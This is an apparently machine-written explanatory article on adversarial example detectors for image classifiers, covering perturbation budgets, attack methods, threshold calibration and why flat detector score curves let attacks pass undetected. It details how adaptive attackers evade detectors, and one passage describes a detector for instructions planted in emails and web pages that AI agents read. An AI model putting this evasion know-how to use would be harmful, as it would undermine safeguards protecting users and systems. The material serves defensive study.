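# How adversarial detector scores vary with perturbation strength, and why flat score curves defeat detection

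## What are a detector score and a perturbation budget?

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. An attacker who alters the picture slightly can often make the classifier choose a wrong class. An adversarial detector is a second component meant to catch such alterations. It gives each input a number, the detector score, with higher values meaning greater suspicion, and the system rejects any input whose score exceeds a threshold, τ. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. A detector's usefulness depends largely on how its score changes as ε grows.

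### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which an input x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if it lies within distance ε of x and the classifier gets it wrong. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true class. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces, a classifier labels an altered photograph of a panda a "gibbon", while a person sees no difference from the original.

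Measuring distance requires a norm, a rule for combining many changes into one number. The two that matter most are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker alters three values by 3, 4 and 0, the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of 5.

Suppose we have a colour photograph of a frog, 32 pixels by 32, the format used in the standard research dataset CIFAR-10. Each pixel holds three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so the photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Most papers divide these by 255 to bring them into the range from 0 to 1, which is why budgets are often written as fractions of 255. An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets each number move by up to 8 steps on the original scale. A green value of 120 may end anywhere between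 112 and 128, and a value of 250 anywhere between 242 and 255, the top of the scale. If all 3,072 numbers move by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 size of the change is about 1.74 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead change just three of the numbers from 0 to 255.

A change of eight steps is usually more than enough to fool an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.013, a little over 3 steps, to push CIFAR-10 images into a randomly chosen wrong class. On ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs, they could produce any label by changing only the lowest bit of each value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use a linear model to explain why such small changes are enough. If the model has n inputs and weights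 of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by ε·m·n. The shift therefore grows with n even though the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. For the frog at 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the size of a typical weight, although no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range.

Budgets do not carry over from one dataset to another. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, went up to ε = 0.30 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only to 0.04 on CIFAR-10. The digits are almost pure black and white, so a person can still read them after heavy changes. Units also differ between papers. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, measure ε on the 0–255 pixel scale, so they write ε = 4 where others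 write 4/255.

### The attacks

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and y is the correct class. For each value in the image, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss, and the attack moves the value by ε in that direction.

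The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this with a smaller step and clips the result after each step to keep it within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is similar but starts from a random point inside the budget. Both find misclassified inputs that a single step misses.

DeepFool approximates the classifier as having straight boundaries between classes, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the real classifier's prediction changes. The result therefore lies just past the real boundary.

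The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves a stated result. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a weighted penalty, and the penalty for a target class t is

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The Z values are logits, the raw class outputs that the network turns into probabilities. The penalty stops falling once the target class's logit exceeds every other class's logit by κ, the attack confidence.

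### Two measures of strength

ε limits how far the input moves, while κ sets the margin by which the classifier must favor the wrong answer, so the two are in different units. PGD has an ε but no κ. It raises the loss as far as it can within the budget, without targeting a particular margin. The standard Carlini-Wagner attack has a κ but no ε, so it requires a set margin without capping the size of the change.

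At κ = 0 the target class only has to tie with the top-scoring other class, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that any further slight change to such an example may restore the original answer. Even rounding the pixels to whole numbers can weaken it. At κ = 20 the network gives the target class at least e²⁰ times the probability of any other class, a ratio of nearly 500 million. *CAAD 2018* (2018) notes that a higher κ often brings a larger perturbation, but the size of the increase depends on the image and the network. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits in two networks trained on the same task and found 5.8 in one and 482 in the other, so a lead of 20 is enormous in the first network but slight in the second.

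A budget is the largest perturbation an attack may use, and some attacks use less. FGSM always uses the full budget ε, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out. DeepFool stops once it has crossed the decision boundary, even if some of the budget remains. BIM can do either, and Tuna and colleagues distinguish a version that stops at the first wrong answer from one that runs through all its iterations and pushes the input deeper into the wrong class. If a DeepFool attack on the frog succeeds with a change of 3/255, raising its budget from 8/255 to 16/255 produces the same picture. Any detector will then give the same score at both budgets, so the plot will be flat between them whichever detector is used.

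### Four kinds of score

Some detectors are trained networks. Metzen and colleagues attach a small network to the classifier and train it on an equal mix of clean and attacked images to output the probability that an input is adversarial. The output is a probability only when the detector's inputs have that same mix.

Predictive uncertainty can serve as a detector score without a separate detector network. The detector runs the same input through the classifier many times with dropout switched on, which disables a random part of the network on each pass, and measures how much the answers vary. They should vary more when the input is unlike the training data. Tuna and colleagues used 50 passes.

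A distance-based score compares the input with the training data, usually in the classifier's last hidden layer, where the network has condensed the image into a few hundred numbers. An input that lies far from the training examples of its predicted class is suspicious. Some methods compute a density or closeness instead, and those values must be negated to fit the convention that a higher score means a more suspicious input.

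Some detectors use reconstruction error as their score, which is the difference between an image and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder trains only on clean images, so it should rebuild them well and attacked images badly. MagNet, a detector from 2017, works this way, and *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) still includes it among its baselines.

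### False positives, detections and AUC

A score of 0.4 from one detector and 40 from another cannot be compared directly, so researchers compare detectors by two rates. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the system rejects. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it rejects at the same threshold. Lowering the threshold τ raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Designers commonly fix the false positive rate by taking τ from the upper tail of the scores of clean inputs, then report the detection rate. For instance, *Learning to Verify* (2026) gives detection rates at a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images.

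AUC measures how well a score separates attacked inputs from clean ones without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 1 means that every attacked input scores higher than every clean one, and 0.5 means that the score does no better than chance. AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate over all values of the threshold τ.

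Tuna and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show why it matters, when reading such figures, whether an attack uses its full budget. When they doubled ε from 0.02 to 0.04, the AUC of their combined detector rose from 0.87 to 0.98 against PGD. Against DeepFool it stayed at 0.96, most likely because DeepFool had already crossed the decision boundary within the smaller budget.

Metzen and colleagues also report what they call detectability, the detector's accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half attacked. This is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs accepted. A detectability of 80% could mean a detection rate of 65% with 5% false positives, or 80% with 20%.

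### One image, three curves

Suppose an attacker runs PGD on the frog at four budgets, using the full budget each time, and the detector's threshold is 0.50. All the numbers are invented.

| Budget ε | Classifier's answer | Detector score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (clean image) | frog | 0.08 | passes, answer correct |
| 2/255 | frog | 0.10 | passes, answer correct |
| 4/255 | bird | 0.12 | passes, answer wrong |
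| 8/255 | bird | 0.21 | passes, answer wrong |
| 16/255 | bird | 0.93 | rejected |

Repeating this for a thousand images gives three curves against ε. The first is the mean score at each budget, which is the usual form of a score curve. The second is the detection rate, the fraction of images the detector rejects. The third is attack success, the fraction of images the classifier gets wrong, whether or not the detector rejects them. For attack success, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack.

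Two sets of images can have the same mean score but different detection rates. If a hundred images all score 0.30, the detector rejects none of them. The mean is also about 0.30 when thirty images score near 1 and seventy score near 0, but the detector then rejects thirty.

The success rate of the best possible attack can never fall as the budget ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to get the success rate at every budget from one measurement per image, the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. The success rate at ε is the share of images for which that perturbation is no larger than ε, with images the classifier already gets wrong counted as needing none. A detector score, by contrast, may rise, stall or fall as the perturbation grows.

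A defender cares most about the undetected success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. The frog counts towards it at 4/255 and at 8/255. You can't calculate this rate from the attack success rate and the detection rate alone. If both are 60%, it could be anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how many of the successful attacks the detector rejects.

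*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) uses a stricter standard. A system is robust on an image at budget ε only if it classifies the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. By that definition, the system fails on the frog at 16/255 even though it rejects the picture in the last row, because an attacker allowed 16/255 can send the version made at 4/255.

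### Oblivious and adaptive attacks

The attacker in the table targeted only the classifier and ignored the detector. This is called an oblivious attack, though Metzen and colleagues call such an attacker "static" and others use "zero-knowledge". An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector to target both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations should assume the attacker knows the defence completely, and they consider withstanding an oblivious attacker a bare minimum. An oblivious test is still informative when the detector fails it, because this shows that the detector can't stop even the weakest attacker.

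The usual adaptive attack changes the quantity that the attacker maximises. Metzen and colleagues replace the classifier's loss with

(1 − σ) · J_classifier + σ · J_detector

where the second term grows as the detector becomes surer that the input is clean. At σ = 0 the attack is oblivious. At σ = 1 it cares only about the detector, and leaving the image untouched would do.

The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. *TriScore* (2026) introduces a detector for inputs unlike the training data and measures how often attacks succeed undetected at a 5% false positive rate. The attacks place a similar weight, λ, on evading the detector. For a classifier called Swin-T, the oblivious attack (λ = 0) succeeded undetected on 16.3% of inputs. The rate rose to 99.3% at λ = 0.5 but fell to 21.6% at λ = 4, presumably because the attack then focused on evading the detector and no longer fooled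 the classifier. Testing only λ = 4 would have made the detector look nearly as strong against an informed attacker as against an oblivious one.

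## How is the rejection threshold chosen?

Designers usually set τ using only clean inputs. They score inputs that were not used to train the detector and place τ at the (1−α) quantile of those scores, where α is the false positive rate they will accept. For example, α = 0.02 puts τ at the 98th percentile, so about 2% of the clean scores exceed it.

### A worked example

Suppose a defender has 1,000 held-out clean images and will tolerate 2% false positives. Setting τ to the 981st smallest score keeps the expected false positive rate just under 2%. The 1,000 scores divide the number line into 1,001 gaps, and the next clean image's score is equally likely to fall in any of them. There are 20 gaps above the 981st score, so the expected rate is 20/1,001. Setting τ to the 980th score would leave 20 of the held-out images above it, exactly 2%, but there are 21 gaps above that score, so the expected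 rate would be 21/1,001, or 2.1%.

Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns scores into decisions with known error rates, makes this correction in general. With n clean scores, the conformal threshold is the kth smallest, where

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here (1 − α)(n + 1) is 980.98, so k is 981. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write the same rule as a p-value. They count the clean scores at least as suspicious as the new one, add 1, and divide by n + 1. The system rejects the input if the result is no larger than α. Since the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), a defender with fewer than 49 clean images can't reject anything at α = 0.02.

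The expected false positive rate of 2% is an average over all the sets of 1,000 clean images that the defender might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set will give a somewhat higher or lower rate. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) gives the distribution of the share of clean inputs accepted, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k), and recommends using it to decide how much data to collect. When the threshold is the 981st of 1,000 scores, the false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, and roughly one set in eight gives a rate above 2.5%. With only 100 clean images, the rule takes the 99th score, the standard error grows to 1.4 points, and about 9% of sets give a rate above 4%.

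Bates and colleagues consider the average guarantee too weak for someone who has only one calibration set. They construct stricter p-values that hold for all but a chosen small fraction of calibration sets, though these sometimes detect fewer outliers. They also derive an upper bound on the false positive rate that holds at every threshold at once, so a defender can choose τ after looking at the clean scores.

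### What the rule guarantees

The guarantee requires the held-out clean scores and the scores of future clean inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. The rule needs no assumption about attacks. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), for instance, allows each outlier to come from a different, arbitrary distribution.

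For the same reason, the rule doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate. A detector that scored every input at random would meet the 2% target but catch only 2% of attacks.

The held-out data must also be clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why the test tends to reject too little when the held-out set contains outliers. Suppose ten of the 1,000 supposedly clean images are attacked and have very high scores. The 981st score then has only nine clean images above it, and the expected false positive rate drops to about 1%. This happens because τ is higher than the defender intended, so more attacks also score below it and go undetected.

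### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false positive rate of 5% can make most alarms false when attacks are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean inputs, which is 4,995. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8%.

Even if the detector caught every attack, the share of alarms that are real attacks would rise only to 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real at a 90% detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

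The false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false, averaged over repeated tests. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats it as the natural measure of error when a system tests many inputs at once. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank whose staff must review every transaction that the system flags. They prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method, still controls this rate on average with conformal p-values, even though these all depend on the same clean set. Given m inputs and a false discovery rate q that the user will accept, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the jth smallest is at most jq/m, and rejects the j inputs with the smallest p-values.

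When attacks are rare, the procedure needs many held-out clean inputs. Suppose a batch of 10,000 inputs contains ten attacks and the defender accepts q = 10%. To reject just those ten, the procedure needs ten p-values of 0.0001 or less, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 held-out clean inputs. With exactly 9,999, the detector would also have to score all ten attacks above every clean input in that set.

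### Four detectors from 2026

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses the plain quantile rule. Its detector, SAEgis, protects vision-language models, which take a picture and a text prompt and reply in text. SAEgis uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of them active at a time. Its designers compare clean and attacked images to find the 256 features, out of 32,768, that respond most to attacks. The detector score is the number of these 256 features active in each part of the image, averaged over all parts. The designers set τ at the 98% quantile of the scores of 100 clean images.

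When the test images came from the same dataset as those 100, the false positive rate stayed close to 2%. It was much higher when the designers set τ on everyday photographs and tested on medical images. The detector caught 92% of attacks, but only 69.1% of the images it flagged were attacked. Half of the test set was clean, so this implies that it flagged about 41 of the 100 clean medical images. A version that averages scores from three layers of the model flagged about 13, more than six times the target. The designers' simpler comparison detector, with the same 2% target, flagged every clean image in one of these cross-dataset tests.

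Another test kept the clean images the same and changed the attack. The designers chose the 256 features using an older attack, SSA-CWA, and tested the detector on a newer one, M-Attack. The false positive rate was about 3%, but the detector caught only 35% of attacked images, compared with 95% when the designers chose the features using M-Attack itself. The scores of clean and attacked images now overlapped, so no threshold would have separated them. The three-layer version caught 99% in the same test.

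Test sets that are half attacks also overstate the share of alarms that are real. In one same-dataset test, the three-layer version caught all 100 attacks and flagged 2 of 100 clean images, so 98% of its alarms were real. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean fewer than 5% of alarms were real.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, had to choose a noise level and a threshold, τ, together. Their detector adds random noise to a medical scan and measures how much the classifier's output changes. The noise disrupts an attacker's perturbation, so the output for an attacked scan tends to shift back towards the original class, while the output for a clean scan barely changes. Stronger noise undoes more of the attack but also affects clean scans more, so τ has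 to rise with the noise level. They tried noise levels from 0.01 to 0.05 and found that 0.03 worked best overall. They set τ at twice the standard deviation of the output change on clean scans, since about 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean.

Over three classifiers, three datasets and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks on average, with a 3.0% false positive rate. But the false positive rate ranged from 0.9% to 5.9% between settings, because a threshold set at two standard deviations falls at the same percentile only when the score distributions have the same shape. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the clean scores would have avoided this problem. The noise level, unlike τ, was not chosen from clean scans alone. The best level was lower for DeepFool, which makes very small changes, than for the other attacks, at 0.01.

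The 94.8% also leaves out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska include failed attacks in their results for one chest X-ray classifier, using a threshold they picked by hand. The detector caught 86.1% of all 624 attacked scans with 3.0% false positives. Among the 429 scans that the classifier had originally classified with high confidence, it caught 98.0% with 1.8% false positives.

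Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, used attacks to set their thresholds. They defend against an attacker who can't see inside the classifier and so must send it thousands of similar queries. Their detector first flags a query when more than 33 of its small patches match those of earlier queries for CIFAR-10, or more than 7 for ImageNet. It then tests whether the classifier's output drifts over the sequence, as it does when an attacker improves an image step by step. A low p-value in this test is suspicious.

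They tuned both stages on a single method, Square Attack. For the second stage they report the following:

| p-value below which the system flags a sequence | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 1% |
| 0.025 (chosen) | 100% | 2% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 5% |

The thresholds transferred well to four other attacks, with detection between 98% and 100%. The false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 but averaged 6% on ImageNet and reached 9% in one test, partly because some photographs have similar backgrounds. All these attacks send long runs of similar queries, so the test covers only a narrow range of attackers. Lee and colleagues also tested an older detector, Blacklight, which averaged 91% detection and 42% false positives on ImageNet with its default settings. After they tuned it for accuracy, it had no false positives, but detection fell to 54%.

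*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) covers text rather than images. Its detector looks for instructions that an attacker has planted in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads for a user. It gives each sentence a probability of being malicious and deletes the sentence if this exceeds 0.5. Liu and colleagues don't derive this threshold from clean data or a target false positive rate. In training, they gave the rare malicious sentences as much total weight as the benign ones, so 0.5 is roughly the break-even point for an equal mix of the two.

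They also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. The table gives results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn, against attackers who adapted their wording to the defence.

| Threshold τ | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
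| no detector | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| 0.25 | 59.6% | 7.3% | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.50 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.75 | 59.2% | 7.5% | 23.3% | 10.3% |

On AgentDojo the threshold τ hardly matters, presumably because most sentences score close to 0 or 1. On AgentDyn a higher τ lets more attacks through. It should also let the agent complete more tasks, since the detector deletes less, but the agent completes fewer when τ rises from 0.50 to 0.75. This drop is probably due to chance, as each set has few tasks.

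### Tuning the threshold on attacked examples

A designer who has attacked examples can choose the τ that best separates them from clean inputs, but that τ depends on how strong the attacks are.

Suppose that clean scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attacked scores have the same spread but a mean of 6 at ε = 8/255 and 2.5 at 4/255. A designer who tunes on equal numbers of clean images and 8/255 attacks will set τ halfway between the means, at 3, which detects 99.9% of those attacks with 0.1% false positives. The same τ detects only 31% of attacks at 4/255. A designer who tunes on the 4/255 attacks instead will choose τ = 1.25, which detects 89% of them but rejects 11% of clean images. The quantile rule at α = 0.02 gives τ = 2.05 regardless of the attack, and detects 67% of attacks at 4/255 and nearly all at 8/255.

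The quantile rule isn't always better, because a designer who knows which attack to expect can tune τ for it, and the thresholds of Lee and colleagues did carry over to similar attacks. But an attacker who knows that τ was tuned at 8/255 has a good reason to use 4/255 if that is enough to fool the classifier. A detector can also depend on the attacks used to build it even when its threshold comes from clean data. SAEgis sets τ using clean images but selects its features using attacked ones, and its single-layer version missed most of the attacks when the attack method changed.

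### High AUC with low detection

A working system uses only one threshold, and a detector with a high AUC can perform badly at that threshold. Suppose 95 of 100 clean images score below 0.5, the other five are unusually blurred and score above 0.7, and every attacked image scores 0.6. An attacked image outscores a clean one 95% of the time, so the AUC is 0.95. For a false positive rate of 2%, τ must be above 0.7, and the detector then catches no attacks. Lowering τ to just under 0.6 would catch every attack, but the false positive rate would be 5%.

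Less contrived scores show the same gap. If clean and attacked scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 50% at 2% false positives. The AUC also counts the detector's performance at false positive rates of 20% or 50%, which few defenders would accept.

### Should a detector reject harmless perturbations?

At 2/255 the classifier still recognised the frog from the earlier example, but under Tramèr's standard, rejecting that picture would not have counted as an error. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that rejection can cause problems. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read correctly, a person may have to step in, and an attacker could cause this on purpose.

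They therefore charge for rejection according to the size of the perturbation, r. One version, the step loss, charges 1 for rejecting any perturbation up to a set fraction of the budget ε and nothing beyond it. Another, the ramp loss, charges

(1 − r/ε)ᵗ

which falls from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget, and falls faster for larger t. For each image the attacker picks whichever is worse for the system: an accepted wrong answer, which costs 1, or the costliest rejection available. The average over images is the total robust loss.

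CCAT, an earlier method, trains a classifier to give attacked inputs low confidence, then rejects low-confidence inputs. It rejects 1.82% of clean MNIST digits. For 75.5% of the digits, it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version at ε = 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, Chen and colleagues found a perturbation of at most 0.02, or 5% of that budget, that CCAT rejects. When they counted these rejections as errors, its loss rose from 0.245 to 0.994.

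Their own method runs a small attack on each incoming image and rejects the image if the classifier's answer changes. In effect, it rejects images too close to the boundary between two classes. Suppose every clean image lies at least ¾ε from the boundary and the system rejects anything within ¼ε of it. A perturbation smaller than ½ε leaves the image outside the rejection zone, so the system accepts it and classifies it correctly. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must move the image at least ¾ε to the boundary and another ¼ε beyond it, for a total of at least ε, the largest perturbation allowed.

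Here the width of the rejection zone serves as τ, and Chen and colleagues again set it on clean data, choosing a width that rejects about 1% of correctly classified images on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The rejection rate across all clean images is probably higher, because misclassified images tend to lie near a boundary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured by the step loss, the attacker won on 42.9% of images against the better of their two versions, compared with 50.0% against the best alternative. At 16/255, the rates were 78.1% and 84.9%.

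There is less reason to tolerate harmless perturbations when the defender can act against the sender as well as the input. Lee and colleagues want their system to raise an alarm while the attacker's queries are still harmless. It raised one after about 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, whereas the attacks they measured needed at least 20,000 queries to succeed against an undefended classifier. An operator could block the account as soon as the alarm is raised. That isn't possible in the traffic sign example, where the car has only one picture and must accept or reject it.

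## Why does a flat or late-rising score curve leave attacks undetected?

An attack on a system with a detector works only if the classifier gets the input wrong and the detector's score stays at or below the threshold τ. A larger perturbation budget ε makes misclassification more likely but usually raises the score. The attacker will choose the ε at which both conditions hold most often. If the score is still near its clean level at an ε where the classifier has begun to fail, attacks at that ε go undetected, however well the detector does at larger values.

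### A model with three score curves

Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacked scores have the same spread around a mean of m(ε). The defender accepts 5% false positives, so the quantile rule puts τ at 1.645. The detection rate at budget ε is then

1 − Φ(1.645 − m(ε))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value falls below z. Suppose also that the attack fools the classifier on 20%, 70%, 95% and 100% of images at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and that its success on an image is independent of whether the detector catches it. The undetected success rate is then

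attack success × (1 − detection rate)

The table compares three curves. In the steady rise, m = 0.75ε. In the late rise, m is 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 3 at the four budgets. In the plateau, m = 0.5 at every budget. Each cell gives the undetected success rate, with the detection rate in brackets. The inputs are invented for illustration.

| Budget ε | Attack success | Steady rise | Late rise | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
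| 1 | 20% | 16% (19%) | 19% (5%) | 17% (13%) |
| 2 | 70% | **39%** (44%) | 65% (7%) | 61% (13%) |
| 4 | 95% | 8% (91%) | **83%** (13%) | 83% (13%) |
| 8 | 100% | under 0.1% (over 99.9%) | 9% (91%) | **87%** (13%) |

The attacker's best result against each curve is in bold. Against the steady rise it is 39%, at ε = 2. A larger budget would fool the classifier more often, but the detector would catch most of the extra successes. Against the late rise, the attacker can go up to ε = 4 with little added risk of detection, and the best result is 83%. Against the plateau, a larger budget never lowers the attacker's result, so the attacker uses the largest.

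A defender who tested the late-rise detector only at ε = 8 would report a 91% detection rate and might think it nearly as good as the steady one, but an attacker could evade it more often by using ε = 4.

The independence assumption has little effect on the comparison. With a detection rate of 13% and an attack success rate of 95%, the undetected success rate must lie between 82% and 87%, however detection and success are related. For the steady rise at ε = 2 the range is much wider, 26% to 56%, but even 56% is well below the undetected success rates for the other two curves.

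Whether a score rises too late depends on the classifier as well as the score. Suppose a more robust classifier were fooled on no more than 5% of images up to ε = 4, and on all of them at ε = 8. With the same late-rise detector, an attacker could then fool the classifier undetected on at most 9% of images.

### Undetected success in real tests

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, argue for this measure over the detection rate alone, because a detector doesn't need to catch attacks that fail. Their detectors flag an image when its reconstruction error exceeds τ, set at the 95th percentile of clean scores. On MNIST, they attacked three networks with PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, counting any wrong answer as a success. Both attacks fooled each network at least 99% of the time. Rounded to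 the nearest percent, 0% of PGD attacks both succeeded and escaped detection, but the Carlini-Wagner attack did so on 19%, 28% and 63% of images, depending on the network.

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, give a version of the table above based on measurements. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and a detector that checks an image's spatial frequencies for unusual patterns. They multiplied the attack success rate by the share of successful attacks that the detector missed, so their figures don't assume that an attack's success is independent of its detection.

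| Budget ε | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: undetected success | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 12.3% | 5.8% | 96.9% | 40.7% |
| 1/255 | 49.6% | 11.3% | 99.9% | 43.6% |
| 2/255 | 93.1% | 4.9% | 100% | 28.0% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.7% |

The detector looks almost perfect at a perturbation budget of 8/255, which Lorenz and colleagues describe as the default in most publications. But on both datasets the attacker does best at 1/255. On ImageNet, that budget already fools the classifier on 99.9% of images, so the attacker has almost nothing to gain from a larger one.

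The ImageNet figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because Lorenz and colleagues didn't hold the false positive rate fixed. They report an F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. If half of their test images were clean, the F1 score at 1/255 implies that the detector rejected about 55% of clean images and 56% of attacked ones, which is hardly better than chance. With τ set for 5% false positives, the detector would have missed nearly all of those attacks.

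### Why moving the threshold doesn't help

Lowering τ catches more attacks at any budget, but on a plateau a high detection rate requires a very high false positive rate. At m = 0.5, allowing 10% false positives instead of 5% raises the detection rate from 13% to 22%, and allowing 20% raises it to 37%. To catch 90% of attacks, the defender has to lower τ to −0.78, which is below the average clean score and rejects about 78% of clean inputs.

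In this model, m must reach 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93, for 90% detection with 5% false positives. The steady curve reaches that level just before ε = 4 and the late one just before ε = 8, but the plateau curve never reaches it.

### Harmless plateaus and misleading averages

A plateau in the score curve is harmful when it lies below τ, or not far enough above it, at budgets that already fool the classifier. If m were 5 at every budget from 1 to 8, the curve would be just as flat as the plateau in the table, but the detector would catch 99.96% of attacks at each budget. If a detector outputs a probability, its curve has to level off somewhere, since its scores can't exceed 1.

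The detection rate can change even when the mean score stays flat. If the mean score of attacked inputs stays at 0.5 while the standard deviation grows from 1 to 3, the detection rate rises from 13% to 35%.

Individual scores can vary widely even when the mean is flat, which can help the attacker. Suppose half the images score 4 at one budget and −3 at another, and the other half do the reverse. The mean is 0.5 at both budgets, and the detector catches half of the attacks at either. But an attacker who can check the scores beforehand and choose a budget for each image will never be caught. In the model above, the attacker uses one budget for all images, so the 39% is a lower bound for an attacker with this freedom. Tramèr's stricter standard accounts for this freedom because it takes the worst perturbation for each image separately.

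### A limit for every score and threshold

How much of this is the fault of a particular score, and how much would defeat any score? The answer depends on how far apart the clean and attacked inputs are as distributions. Let P be the distribution of clean inputs and Q the distribution of attacked ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to the same set of inputs:

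TV(P, Q) = sup over all sets A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Now take any detector with score s and threshold τ, and let R be the set of inputs it rejects, those with s(x) > τ. Its false positive rate is P(R) and its detection rate is Q(R). Since R is one of the sets A in the definition,

detection rate − false positive rate = Q(R) − P(R) ≤ TV(P, Q)

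This limit holds for every threshold τ and any score, whether a neural network or a simple distance, because the proof assumes nothing about the score. If the distance between the clean and adversarial distributions is 0.10, a detector with 5% false positives can catch at most 15% of attacks. If 95% of those attacks fool the classifier, at least 80% of them both fool it and go undetected, even if the two outcomes are not independent.

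The same inequality appears in other fields. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to limit attacks on private data, and gives it a geometric reading. If we plot the detection rate against the false positive rate, the curve can't rise more than TV above the diagonal line of random guessing. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) derives it from a classical result, Le Cam's lemma, and quotes a related limit on AUC:

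AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

At a distance of 0.10 the AUC can't exceed 0.595.

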